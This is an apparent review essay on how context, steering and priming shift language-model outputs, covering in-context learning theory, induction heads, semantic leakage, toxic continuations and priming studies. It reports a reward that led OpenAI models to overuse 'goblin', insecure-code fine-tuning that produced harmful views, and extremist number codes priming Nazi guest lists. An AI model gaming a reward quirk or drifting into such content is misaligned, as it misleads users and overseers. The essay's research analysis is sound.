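In *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) applied this reasoning to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the context while its weights stay fixed. One of their prompts has the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although its developers did not explicitly train it to learn from examples. Xie and colleagues explain that online biographies typically give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. The first two lines are evidence that the text follows this pattern, in which case Marie Curie's nationality would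 come next.

In their theory, the source is a hidden variable called a concept. Each document has one concept, which sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. As in the two-source example, the prediction for the next token is an average over all concepts, weighted by their probabilities given the prompt.

A prompt that strings examples together doesn't look like a training document. In a biography, an occupation might follow "German", but "Mahatma Gandhi" would not. Every join between two examples is therefore improbable text, which adds noise to the likelihood ratios. Xie and colleagues proved that the evidence from the examples can still outweigh this noise. For each rival concept, they add up its KL divergence from the right concept over the tokens of one example, and compare the total with the largest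 error that the joins can introduce. If the total is larger for every rival, the rivals' combined weight goes to zero as the number of examples grows, and the most probable answer becomes the correct one. Longer examples help because each one adds more evidence for the same number of joins.

The proof assumes that the model reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly and that the right concept was among those in the training text. Xie and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by training small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. They then gave the networks prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) reached 60%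 accuracy with four layers and 85% with sixteen. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 96%.

Examples did not help networks trained on only one concept, or on text with random transitions between tokens. They also didn't help when the prompt came from a concept missing from the training text. This suggests that a context selects among patterns the model already has and can't supply new ones. But the artificial text was much simpler than language, and five concepts leave little room for combining old patterns into new ones. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists several later theories that keep the Bayesian idea but relax some of the assumptions. One treats in-context learning as a kind of topic modelling, in which the examples show what the task is about.

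### Examples and steering on one scale

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested a Bayesian model on ordinary chat models. They define a chat model's "belief" in a concept as the concept's probability given the context. They used both examples in the context and activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the network directly. Researchers run the network on two contrasting sets of text, subtract one set's average internal vector from the other's, and add a multiple of the difference at one layer while the network processes new text.

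Their equation for the log-odds of a concept has three terms:

log-odds = b + γ × N^(1−α) + a × m

Here b is the prior log-odds, N is the number of examples in the context that fit the concept, and m is the strength of the steering. Bigelow and colleagues estimate a, b, γ and α from the data. In the two-source example, every word added the same amount to the log-odds, which corresponds to α = 0. Earlier measurements had shown that each further example adds less than the one before, so the researchers let α be positive. If α were 0.5 in the two-source example, five forum-like words would bring the forum's weight to 3.5% instead of 76%, and the forum would need nineteen words instead of five to outweigh the help desk.

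The equation predicts that the probability of the behaviour follows a sigmoid as N^(1−α) increases, and another sigmoid as the steering gets stronger. It also predicts that the two effects add in log-odds, so one can calculate how many examples it takes to make the behaviour more likely than not at any steering strength.

The main tests used yes-or-no questionnaire items and five personas whose answers the models would not normally give, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. The context contained other items answered in character. For Llama 3.1 8B, the equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities, and the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones. For two models of similar size, the correlations for probabilities and crossovers were 0.98 and 0.91 (Qwen 2.5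 7B) and 0.97 and 0.97 (Gemma 2 9B). The result for Llama 3.1 70B was also 0.98, though it needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. In a test that replaced personas with examples of financial news whose sentiment labels were swapped, the correlation was 0.96. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

These fits are very good, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. A sigmoid with four adjustable constants can follow many smooth rising curves, and the left-out data came from the same personas at different steering strengths, so predicting it was mostly interpolation. The equation also describes averages over 100 random contexts, not individual contexts. The exponent α came from earlier measurements, not from Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change to the prior because it shifts the log-odds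 by the same amount in every context, but a fixed piece of extra evidence would have the same effect. Additivity also fails under very strong steering, when the answers drift towards chance.

Even so, the equation explains how the log-odds can keep rising while a growing context has almost no visible effect on the output, until a few more examples of the same kind change it completely.

### From a concept to its neighbours

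Text may be evidence for or against several concepts at once. For example, a sad passage may also make anger more likely and happiness less likely. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) studies how such concepts are related. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories one sentence at a time and, after each sentence, asked it to rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was from 0 to 10. For each rating, they averaged the eleven possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. They did the same for six genres and six arbitrarily chosen concepts.

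They predicted that a few dimensions would be enough to describe the ratings, that related concepts would lie close together, and that the network's internal vectors would have a similar layout. To test the last prediction, they also recorded the vectors while the model processed the story alone, without any question about emotions. A linear formula applied to the ninth layer's vectors predicted both emotion and genre ratings in new stories with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distances between concepts in the ratings correlated with distances in the internal vectors at 0.92 for emotions and 0.89 for genres. The layout of the emotions also closely matched one that psychologists had derived from people's ratings of emotion words (a correlation of 0.93).

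When the researchers steered the model towards sadness, its ratings for anger also rose and its ratings for happiness fell. The distance between two concepts partly predicted the size of this spillover, with a correlation of 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres.

This helps explain why a prime can affect content it never mentions. If a network represents sadness and anger in overlapping ways, anything that shifts one will tend to shift the other. But the spillover came from steering, and text that happens to be sad may not produce it. Six emotions also give only fifteen distances, so the correlations are based on few data points. The formula's error was nearly as small for the arbitrary concepts (0.11), which suggests that estimating a rating from the internal vectors doesn't depend on their being neatly arranged. The study also doesn't test Bayes' rule itself, which would require knowing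 how probable each sentence is under each concept, and nobody has those figures for free text.

### How attention and feed-forward layers use the context

Bayes' rule specifies the ideal probabilities but not how a network computes them. A transformer keeps a vector at every position in the context. Each vector starts as a code for the token and its position, and each of the transformer's layers adds something to it. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the logits for the next token. Earlier words can affect that vector only through attention.

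Each layer contains many attention heads. At every position, a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current position's query by the key at each position so far, including the current one, to get one score per position. A softmax, the same function that turns logits into probabilities, converts the scores into weights. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the sum to the current position's vector. With scores of 3, 1 and 0, for example, the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so most of the information comes from the first position. In the text "The router keeps flashing red. You could try to", attention can carry information about "router" and "flashing" to the final "to".

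The layers also contain feed-forward networks, which process each position separately. Each network has thousands of units, and a unit becomes active when the vector at that position matches some pattern. An active unit adds another vector to that one, which can raise the logits of a whole group of associated tokens. Once attention has brought in the information about the flashing router, units that respond to faulty equipment could raise the logits of "reset", "restart" and "unplug", even though none of these words has appeared in the text. A crude passage can raise the logits of crude words in the same way. This is a simplification, because many units respond to several unrelated patterns and the final logits depend on many units at once.

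### Induction heads and repeated text

Some attention heads, called induction heads, continue sequences that have already occurred in the context. If token A was followed by token B earlier and A appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives the example of a text that contains "The cat sat on the mat". When "The cat" appears again, induction heads make "sat on the mat" more likely.

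The operation takes two heads in different layers. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes it as matching a prefix and then copying. Suppose an angry customer writes "Norvane crooks" about a broadband company called Norvane, and that both words are single tokens. A head in an earlier layer adds information about each token's predecessor to that token's vector, so the vector at "crooks" records that "Norvane" came before it. When the company's assistant later writes "Norvane" in its reply, the induction head's query at that position matches keys that record "Norvane" as the preceding token. The induction head therefore puts most of its weight on "crooks", copies that token's identity and raises its logit. Other parts of the network may still make "crooks" unlikely, but it is more likely than it would have been without the customer's message.

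*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models depend on induction heads by setting the output of all these heads to zero while the models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance level. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect. In these sequences, earlier tokens were the only basis for prediction, so induction heads probably matter less for ordinary text, where a model can also use grammar and facts.

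Training produces induction heads without anyone designing them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses how one forms in a simplified two-layer transformer and finds that the training time required grows with the square of the context length. The heads presumably form because a name or phrase that has occurred once in a real document is far more likely to occur again than its overall frequency suggests. Copying takes little computation and follows Bayes' rule in the sense that it raises the probability of text that has already occurred.

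Copying also works on sequences that the training text never contained, such as an invented product name. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* points out that induction heads can therefore work outside the distribution of the training text, as long as the early part of a context is representative of what comes later. This limits the conclusion from Xie and colleagues' experiments that a context can only select existing patterns, because a context can also supply new strings of tokens, which the model repeats using a general method it learned in training.

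### Heads that suppress copying

A word's presence in the context can also make it less likely. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, identified an attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that has this effect. When earlier layers have raised a token's logit and that token also occurs earlier in the context, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit.

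For example, after "The engineer replaced the router and then tested the", earlier layers may raise the probability of "router", partly because it has just appeared. People sometimes repeat "router" in such a sentence, but "connection" or "line" is more likely. A network with no limit on copying would give repeated words too much probability, an error that pretraining penalises and copy suppression reduces.

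When a word appears in the context, it therefore makes several contributions to its own logit, some positive and some negative. Whether their sum is positive or negative depends on the word, the position and the model, so knowing that both kinds of head exist isn't enough to predict the result. This matters especially when an instruction names a word the model should avoid. A later section covers layer-by-layer measurements of that case.

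### Where models depart from Bayes' rule

Coin flips are a good test of the Bayesian account because the correct answer is easy to calculate. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured the probabilities that several open models gave to "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling base models the coin's bias had little effect, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better. Showing the models actual flips worked better than describing the coin. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, but even a hundred did not make them fully match the coin's true bias.

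Gupta and colleagues also used a sequence in which the coin had a 75% chance of heads for the first 50 flips and a 25% chance for the next 50. The models' probabilities followed the change faster than Bayes' rule allows for a coin with a fixed bias. A modified rule, in which the weight of each flip shrinks by a constant factor with every new one, fitted much better. With a factor of 0.95, for example, a flip from twenty places back counts 36% as much as a new one. Discounting older evidence makes sense for text that changes topic, and a Bayesian who expected the coin to change would also do it. Coin flips can't establish that models treat ordinary text in the same way, but if they do, a crude message just before the reply has more influence than an equally informative polite one much earlier in the conversation.

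A more basic problem is that language models often give different predictions when the same examples come in a different order. An exact Bayesian prediction doesn't change with order when the order carries no information. For repeated flips of one coin, for example, it depends only on the number of heads and tails. Even in Xie and colleagues' artificial setting, rearranging the same four examples changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Some of this change may be justified, because reordering the examples also changes the transitions between them, which are evidence too.

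Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a stricter test. A model gains no new information about the coin by sampling its own continuation, so its predictions should stay the same on average. The two-source example has this property. A forum-like word in the model's own output raises the forum's weight and a help-desk word lowers it, but the changes cancel out on average over all the words the model might produce. A single reply can become crude after a forum-like word, but the average over many replies shouldn't drift.

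Falck and colleagues gave models 50 coin flips and had them generate more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor over 25 further flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but the models drifted outside that range more often over 100 flips. All the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed a test with normally distributed numbers, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test with short texts about symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The models they tested, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now several years old, and all the data were artificial. But the drift is worrying if it also occurs in ordinary text, because a long reply would move away from the predictions that the user's context supported, with no new evidence to justify the change.

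Irrelevant text can also change the prediction, even though its likelihood ratio should be close to 1. In some versions of Xie and colleagues' experiment, a network did better with no examples than with one or a few, and recovered only as the number of examples grew. They suspect that the unnatural layout of the prompt lowered its accuracy at first. Such effects are plausible because an induction head can copy a phrase whether or not the phrase is evidence about the source.

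Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, defend a weaker version of the Bayesian account. They accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, but argue that the useful question is how much worse this makes the predictions. They measure this as the extra surprisal per prediction compared with an exact Bayesian predictor. After 256 random symbols, the excess for Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.020 bits with two possible symbols and 0.039 bits with four. For the 14B model, it was 0.011 and 0.022 bits. Before scoring, they mixed each model's distribution with 1% of a uniform one, which prevents extreme penalties. The models' predictions were also closer to Bayes' rule than to the plain frequencies of the symbols so far, especially after only a few symbols, when plain frequencies give any symbol that hasn't appeared yet a probability of zero.

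The fit was worse on a harder task, predicting the next digit in a series of paired numbers, where the excess for the 7B model was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 bits after 100. Chlon and colleagues also proved that averaging a model's predictions over all equivalent orders can only reduce the expected surprisal, so the reduction measures how much surprisal an arbitrary order adds.

Their reply is convincing for average predictions, and the two sides disagree less about the facts than about what "Bayesian" should mean. It is less convincing for rare content, because rare events barely change average surprisal. The hundredfold difference in the first section's example amounted to only about 0.005 bits, half the smallest excess that Chlon and colleagues report. A model could therefore be very close to Bayes' rule by their measure and still respond to a prime far more strongly or weakly than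 the two-source calculation predicts.

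## How much do related words shift what a model says?

Bayes' rule predicts which way a related word should shift a model's probabilities, but measuring the size of the shift in a real network requires an experiment. The usual experiment comes from psychology, where people respond faster to "pilot" just after reading "airplane" than just after reading "table", an effect called semantic priming. With a language model, researchers can look up the probability of "pilot" or count how often it appears in samples, instead of timing responses.

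### One target and three contexts

The design needs one target and several contexts that differ only in the prime, the word or passage whose influence is under test. Suppose the target is "pilot" and the sentence is "I want to become a ___". With invented figures, the probability of "pilot" might be 0.020 after a related prime ("airplane."), 0.004 after an unrelated prime ("table.") and 0.010 with no prime. "Pilot" is then twice as likely after the related prime as with no prime, but five times as likely as after the unrelated one. The ratios differ because any stray word in front of a sentence is odd, and here the oddity alone lowers the probability of "pilot" by more than half. Both primes are equally odd, so comparing them isolates the effect of the link between "airplane" and "pilot". The comparison with no prime is still needed to find out whether an addition to a prompt has made some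 content more likely than before.

In *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020) ran this test on BERT, an early Google model that fills in a blank using the text on both sides. They took 2,112 targets from experiments with people, each with a related and an unrelated prime. They put each target in eleven sentences, ranging from some where many words could fill the blank to others where the context nearly determined the word. They then subtracted the target's surprisal after the related prime from its surprisal after the unrelated one. In the invented example, this difference is 2.3 bits.

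Related primes helped less as the sentence narrowed the choice of words. Synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category had the strongest effects.

When the sentence already made one word very likely, related primes often lowered that word's probability. In "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", the larger of two BERT models gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 after the prime "meteorite". After "pork", "bacon" dropped out of the top five words, so its probability was at most 0.03. In a sentence about a young artist who spent many hours a day on something, "painting" had a probability of 0.79 after "champagne" but only 0.10 after "drawing", because the model gave "drawing" itself 0.88. The smaller model often did the same. When a sentence's most expected word had a probability above roughly 0.7, a one-word related prime raised the target above both baselines in fewer than half of the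 cases.

A related word in the prompt can make most words in a group more likely while making one of them less likely. A developer who tracks only one undesired word could therefore miss that its synonyms have become more likely.

Chat models predict the next token instead of filling in blanks, so the BERT results may not carry over exactly. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) summarizes Michaelov and colleagues' finding that, in GPT-type models, words that resemble their context in meaning tend to have lower surprisal. The correlation is −0.48 in GPT-2 and −0.46 or −0.61 in GPT-3, depending on the measure of resemblance. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the resemblance causes the lower surprisal. Documents mostly stay on one topic, so related words are often good predictions for other reasons too.

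### Word meanings and sentence structures

A prime can also change which meaning of a word a model uses. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of ChatGPT a list of 44 sentences, followed by 39 ambiguous words such as "post", and asked for a word associated with each. For some of these words, the list included a sentence that used one of the meanings, such as "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm". For others, it included a similar sentence with a synonym ("job" instead of "post"), or no such sentence. They did the same with Vicuna, an open 13-billion-parameter model, and presented every item to each model 1,000 times.

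| Sentence earlier in the context | ChatGPT: share of associates that fit the primed meaning | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the ambiguous word itself | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Uses a synonym | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Both models showed a small rise after a synonym, but neither rise was statistically significant, although ChatGPT's was close (p = 0.057). The sentence about a job in an accountancy firm has much the same topic whether it uses "post" or a synonym, so most of the effect came from repeating "post". However, one sentence among 44 is a weak prime, and a context entirely about jobs might have had a larger effect.

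Models also pick up sentence structure from the prompt. In English, the same gift can be described with a double object ("the boss gave the dog a bone") or a prepositional object ("the boss gave a bone to the dog"). In *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) put a prime sentence before a target sentence that shared no nouns or verbs with it. They measured how much higher the target's log-probability was after a prime with the same structure than after a prime with the same content in the other structure. They also tested active and passive sentences. In GPT-2 Large, the matching prime made the target more probable in 60.5% of cases for active targets, 81.0% for passives, 65.4% for prepositional objects and 72.1% for double objects, where chance would be 50%. The passive is much rarer than the active in English, and people also show stronger priming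 with rarer structures.

The effect was larger when the two sentences shared words, and repeating the verb increased it more than repeating all the nouns. It was strongest when the prime came directly before the target. With three filler sentences in between, the effect dropped sharply for the two ways of describing a gift but mostly remained for active and passive sentences. The effect also grew with each additional prime, up to five, the most that Sinclair and colleagues tried. Some of that growth may be due to longer contexts, because they compared several matching primes with a single mismatched one.

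The measured effect also depends on the baseline. In a hand-annotated sample from *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026), three models wrote more prepositional-object sentences after an unrelated sentence with that structure than with no context. When the baseline context contained a sentence of some other kind, the differences were still positive but no longer statistically significant. Part of the apparent priming may therefore come from having any sentence before the target.

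### When an irrelevant detail colours the output

In these experiments the prime is usually a fair clue to what comes next. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, instead tested details that should not affect the answer. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "school bus driver". Told that a man likes koalas, it named eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. They call this semantic leakage. The literal meaning of an idiom can leak too. When a story said that a woman got cold feet before a speech, GPT-4 continued it by giving her an ankle injury.

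To measure leakage, the study used 109 test prompts containing an irrelevant detail and a control version of each without it. Automatic measures of similarity in meaning then compared the continuations of both prompts with the detail. The Leak-Rate is the percentage of pairs in which the test prompt's continuation is closer in meaning to the detail than the control prompt's continuation is, with ties counting as half. A model with no leakage should score 50%. All 13 models tested, from the GPT and Llama families, scored between 61% and 86%, depending on the model and the similarity measure. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also compared the texts. Their judgements gave Llama 3 70B Instruct an average Leak-Rate of 66.7%, compared with 71% to 77% from the automatic measures.

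A model would have a Leak-Rate of 75% if only half of its continuations leaked, because about half of the rest would be closer to the detail by chance. By the same reasoning, the human figure of 66.7% corresponds to leakage in about a third of the pairs. Gonen and colleagues chose details with strong associations, so the rate for details in ordinary prompts is probably lower.

In the Llama family, instruction-tuned models generally leaked more than their base models. Llama 3 8B rose from 69.6% to 78.1% on one measure. Gonen and colleagues suspect that post-training rewards specific, informative answers, and that an answer seems more specific when it picks up a detail from the prompt. Leakage in the Llama models was also highest at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. The leaked word was therefore often the model's most probable output, so a developer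 can't eliminate leakage by making sampling less random.

Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger link between prompt and output than one would expect in natural text, but their test doesn't measure how strong the link is in natural text. A person who writes "He likes koalas. His favourite food is" may well be setting up a joke about eucalyptus. If so, "eucalyptus" is a good prediction of the next word, even though it's a bad guess about a real person's favourite food. Leak-Rate can't distinguish a model that has learned to predict such jokes from one that exaggerates the association.

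Related words can shift a model's output even when they describe someone else, so the effect probably doesn't come only from the model inferring what a person who likes koalas would eat. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this with prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models tested still had Leak-Rates well above 50%, and four of them leaked more when the names differed.

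They then used details that people associate with one gender. In one version a person shops at a flower shop, and in another the person only walks past it. For four base models, Chen and colleagues measured the log-odds that the next sentence would start with a female rather than a male word. Compared with a neutral sentence, shopping moved the log-odds towards the stereotype by 0.81 on average and walking past moved them by 0.66, which multiplies the odds by 2.2 and 1.9. Across all nine models, a female-associated detail in the background raised the share of answers that said the person was female from 14.2% to 34.8%. As with the koalas, some of the shift may be correct as a prediction of text, but it's a poor basis for stating the gender of a stranger who only walked past a shop.

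### Does leakage grow with the size of the model?

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, ran the test of Gonen and colleagues on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and added 720 prompts about colours. On the new prompts, the Leak-Rates from the smallest model to the largest were 61%, 72%, 77% and 73% by one similarity measure, and 61%, 70%, 80% and 66% by the other. The 3-billion-parameter model scored highest, mostly because it repeated words from the prompt. The smallest model often ignored the colour in the prompt. For example, it wrote that a woman saw a tree in the yard whatever the colour of the house. Its low score is not much of an advantage, because it came from making less use of the context.

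*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) found a much sharper effect of model size. Models were given a word, in most conditions with an instruction to keep it secret (discussed in a later section), and asked to write a short story. A second model, or another copy of the same one, then saw two stories written with different words and had to pick the one written with a given word. With the secrecy instruction, the guesser did no better than chance on stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but was right 84% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter model. For Google's Gemma 3, it was right 59% of the time with 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% with 12 and 27 billion. By default the same model wrote and guessed, so if the small models also guessed about their own stories, some of the difference may be due to poor guessing.

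Without the secrecy instruction, the guesser was right 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five main models. This is less striking than it sounds, because a model that reads "Your word is 'violin'" and then a request for a story could reasonably take the word as the topic.

The type of text also mattered. Short jokes revealed nothing about the word, because several models told the same stock joke whatever the word was. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 told one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Misra and colleagues similarly found that a prime has little influence on BERT when the rest of the context nearly determines the output. A story leaves hundreds of choices open, and a slight preference at each can add up to something a reader notices.

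### Toxic prompts and toxic continuations

The standard early benchmark for undesired content is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from web pages linked on Reddit. The researchers gave the openings to five models and scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be rude or to drive people out of a conversation. They counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and recorded whether at least one was toxic.

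| Context | GPT-2: chance of at least one toxic text in 25 | Equivalent rate per text |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompt | 0.88 | 8.1% |
| Non-toxic prompt | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| No prompt | 0.33 | 1.6% |

The last column converts the published figures by assuming that all prompts in a group carry the same risk. Because the risk varies between prompts, the true average rates after both kinds of prompt must be higher. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times as large as the version of GPT-2 in this test, had almost the same results (0.87 after toxic prompts and 0.50 after harmless prompts). The chance of at least one toxic text was also high after harmless prompts, partly because it covers 25 attempts.

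This is weaker evidence for priming than a matched experiment would provide, because the toxic openings differ from the others in topic and source as well as in rudeness, and any of these could affect the continuation.

The original sentences are not a useful human baseline either, because Gehman and colleagues chose equal numbers of them from four levels of toxicity. A sentence that scores high despite a mild first half must have a toxic second half. In this sample, the toxicity of the first half has a slightly negative correlation (−0.08) with that of the second. *GLaM* (2021), the paper on a Google model of that name, attributes the relatively high toxicity of human continuations after mild prompts to this sampling. In the same test, the toxicity of GLaM's own continuations closely followed that of the prompt.

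Later open models still do this. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that base models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 answered toxic prompts with toxic text more than 98% of the time, and that instruction-tuned versions did so less. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) stress-tested four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on ToxiGen, another set of prompts, and found that between 33.7% and 39.5% of their responses were toxic. Toxic prompts can therefore still bring out toxic text after post-training, at least in small open models. The two papers used different prompts and scoring methods, so comparing their percentages doesn't show how much instruction tuning helped. The large commercial models have had much more post-training, so these figures are weak evidence about them.

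### Five numbers before a dinner party

*Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (Abram, 2026) tested larger commercial models with primes that have no obvious connection to the question. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning a model on code with security holes made it express harmful views on unrelated subjects. Putting up to 256 examples of such code in GPT-4o's context, without changing its weights, did not have this effect. Abram thought a more capable model and a different kind of example might change the result.

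Each prompt contained five examples in which an assistant is told to think about a number and answers with one. Then came the real question, which asked for 20 historical or fictional figures to invite to a dinner party. There were ten conditions:

- no examples at all
- arbitrary numbers, such as 284
- nonsense strings, such as "blarn"
- memorable but harmless numbers, such as 42
- lucky or spiritual numbers, such as 7
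- taboo numbers, such as 13
- numbers linked to emergencies or crime, such as 911
- numbers that extremists use as codes
- numbers from science fiction, such as 2001
- a mixture of neutral, lucky and dark numbers

Abram ran every condition 100 times on each of three Claude models from Anthropic, at a temperature of 0.5 and with the examples in random order. A program extracted the guests' names and sorted them into categories. Five of the categories counted as dark, including authoritarian rulers, dark fictional characters and Nazis. The main result was the average number of dark guests per response, compared with the condition without examples.

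Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, listed much the same guests in every condition: scientists, activists, artists and fictional heroes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the middle model, shifted most, and a few of its lists after the extremist codes consisted entirely of Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, also moved towards darker and more authoritarian figures, but it shifted a quarter to half as much as Sonnet and never produced a list of Nazi leaders.

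The nonsense strings had a different effect on Sonnet. In about 40% of responses, it abandoned the dinner party and wrote more nonsense. Abram takes this as evidence that the format of the examples affects the output separately from their meaning. A plausible mechanism is the induction heads described in the previous section, which continue patterns from earlier in the context, though the experiment didn't include measurements of the model's internals.

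Sonnet's lists also became darker with every set of examples, even the lucky numbers. The meaning of the numbers can't explain the darkening that all the sets share, so the condition without examples is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of meaning. The arbitrary numbers would be a better baseline, because they have the same format and no strong associations. The clearest sign that meaning matters too is that the Nazi guest lists match the extremist codes so closely. But the codes are not really irrelevant, because a reader who saw five of them in a row would form a view of whoever had picked them. In the previous section's terms, they are strong evidence about what kind of text this is.

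Abram concludes that susceptibility increases with capability, at least within the range tested, and suggests that Haiku lacks the cultural associations that the effect depends on. Three models are too few to establish this, and they also differ in their training data and post-training. Opus, the most capable of the three, also shifted less than Sonnet. Abram suggests that Opus may recognise the examples as irrelevant, or that stronger safety training may keep its output away from extremes, but the experiment can't show which is right. Holtzman and West tested the same versions of Sonnet and Opus with secret words and found Opus more susceptible. The guesser was right about 78% of Opus's stories and 70% of Sonnet's, so which model is more susceptible seems to depend on the task.

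The study also has only one author and one task, and it uses a classifier that Abram built. Whether a morally complex figure such as Napoleon counts as dark is a matter of judgement, and different categories could change the size of the shift. A hundred runs are enough to detect a change in the average guest list but too few to measure how often a rare output occurs. If three lists in a hundred consisted of Nazi leaders (Abram says only that there were a few), the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. As Abram proposes, researchers need to repeat the study on open models, where they can compare versions with and without safety training.

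### Goblins in ChatGPT

The most striking figure comes from a deployed product rather than an experiment. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes how its models started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. It rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the Nerdy personality. The published parts of the system prompt for this personality ask for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world, but do not mention goblins.

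The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Relative to its share of responses, that is 66.7 ÷ 2.5, or 26.7. For all other responses it is 33.3 ÷ 97.5, or 0.34. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with the Nerdy personality. This is far more than in the other comparisons:

| Comparison | Lower rate | Higher rate | Odds multiplied by |
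|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues: ChatGPT's associates that fit a meaning, without and with a prime | 33% | 53% | 2.3 |
| Chen and colleagues: answer "female", after a neutral scene and one with a female-associated detail | 14.2% | 34.8% | 3.2 |
| Gehman and colleagues: at least one toxic text in 25 from GPT-2, after non-toxic and toxic prompts | 48% | 88% | 7.9 |
| OpenAI: "goblin" mentions per response, without and with the Nerdy personality | not given | not given | about 78 (ratio of rates) |

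A large factor is not surprising for a rare word, because its probability has much more room to grow than that of a common answer. In the previous section's two-source example, three mildly informative words raised the probability of a swear word 106-fold. But we can't attribute the whole factor of 78 to the Nerdy prompt.

Part of this effect came from training. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach its models the Nerdy personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for that personality tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The model had thus learned to associate this system prompt with goblins. A similar prompt not used in training might have had a much smaller effect.

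Users had also chosen the setting themselves. People who want a nerdy assistant may ask more often about fantasy games or folklore, where goblins are a normal topic, and may write in ways that invite whimsical replies. To isolate the effect of the prompt, OpenAI would have to send the same messages to the same model with and without the Nerdy prompt and compare how often the replies mention goblins.

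The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy setting. During training, mentions of goblins rose with the Nerdy prompt and by nearly the same proportion without it. Goblins became more common in both cases, but the prompt still multiplied their rate by about as much as before. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples, so a word made more common by the reward can end up in the data for later training. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

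OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, not to talk about goblins. OpenAI's post gives no figure for how well the instruction worked.

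## Why can content that a model was trained to avoid come back?

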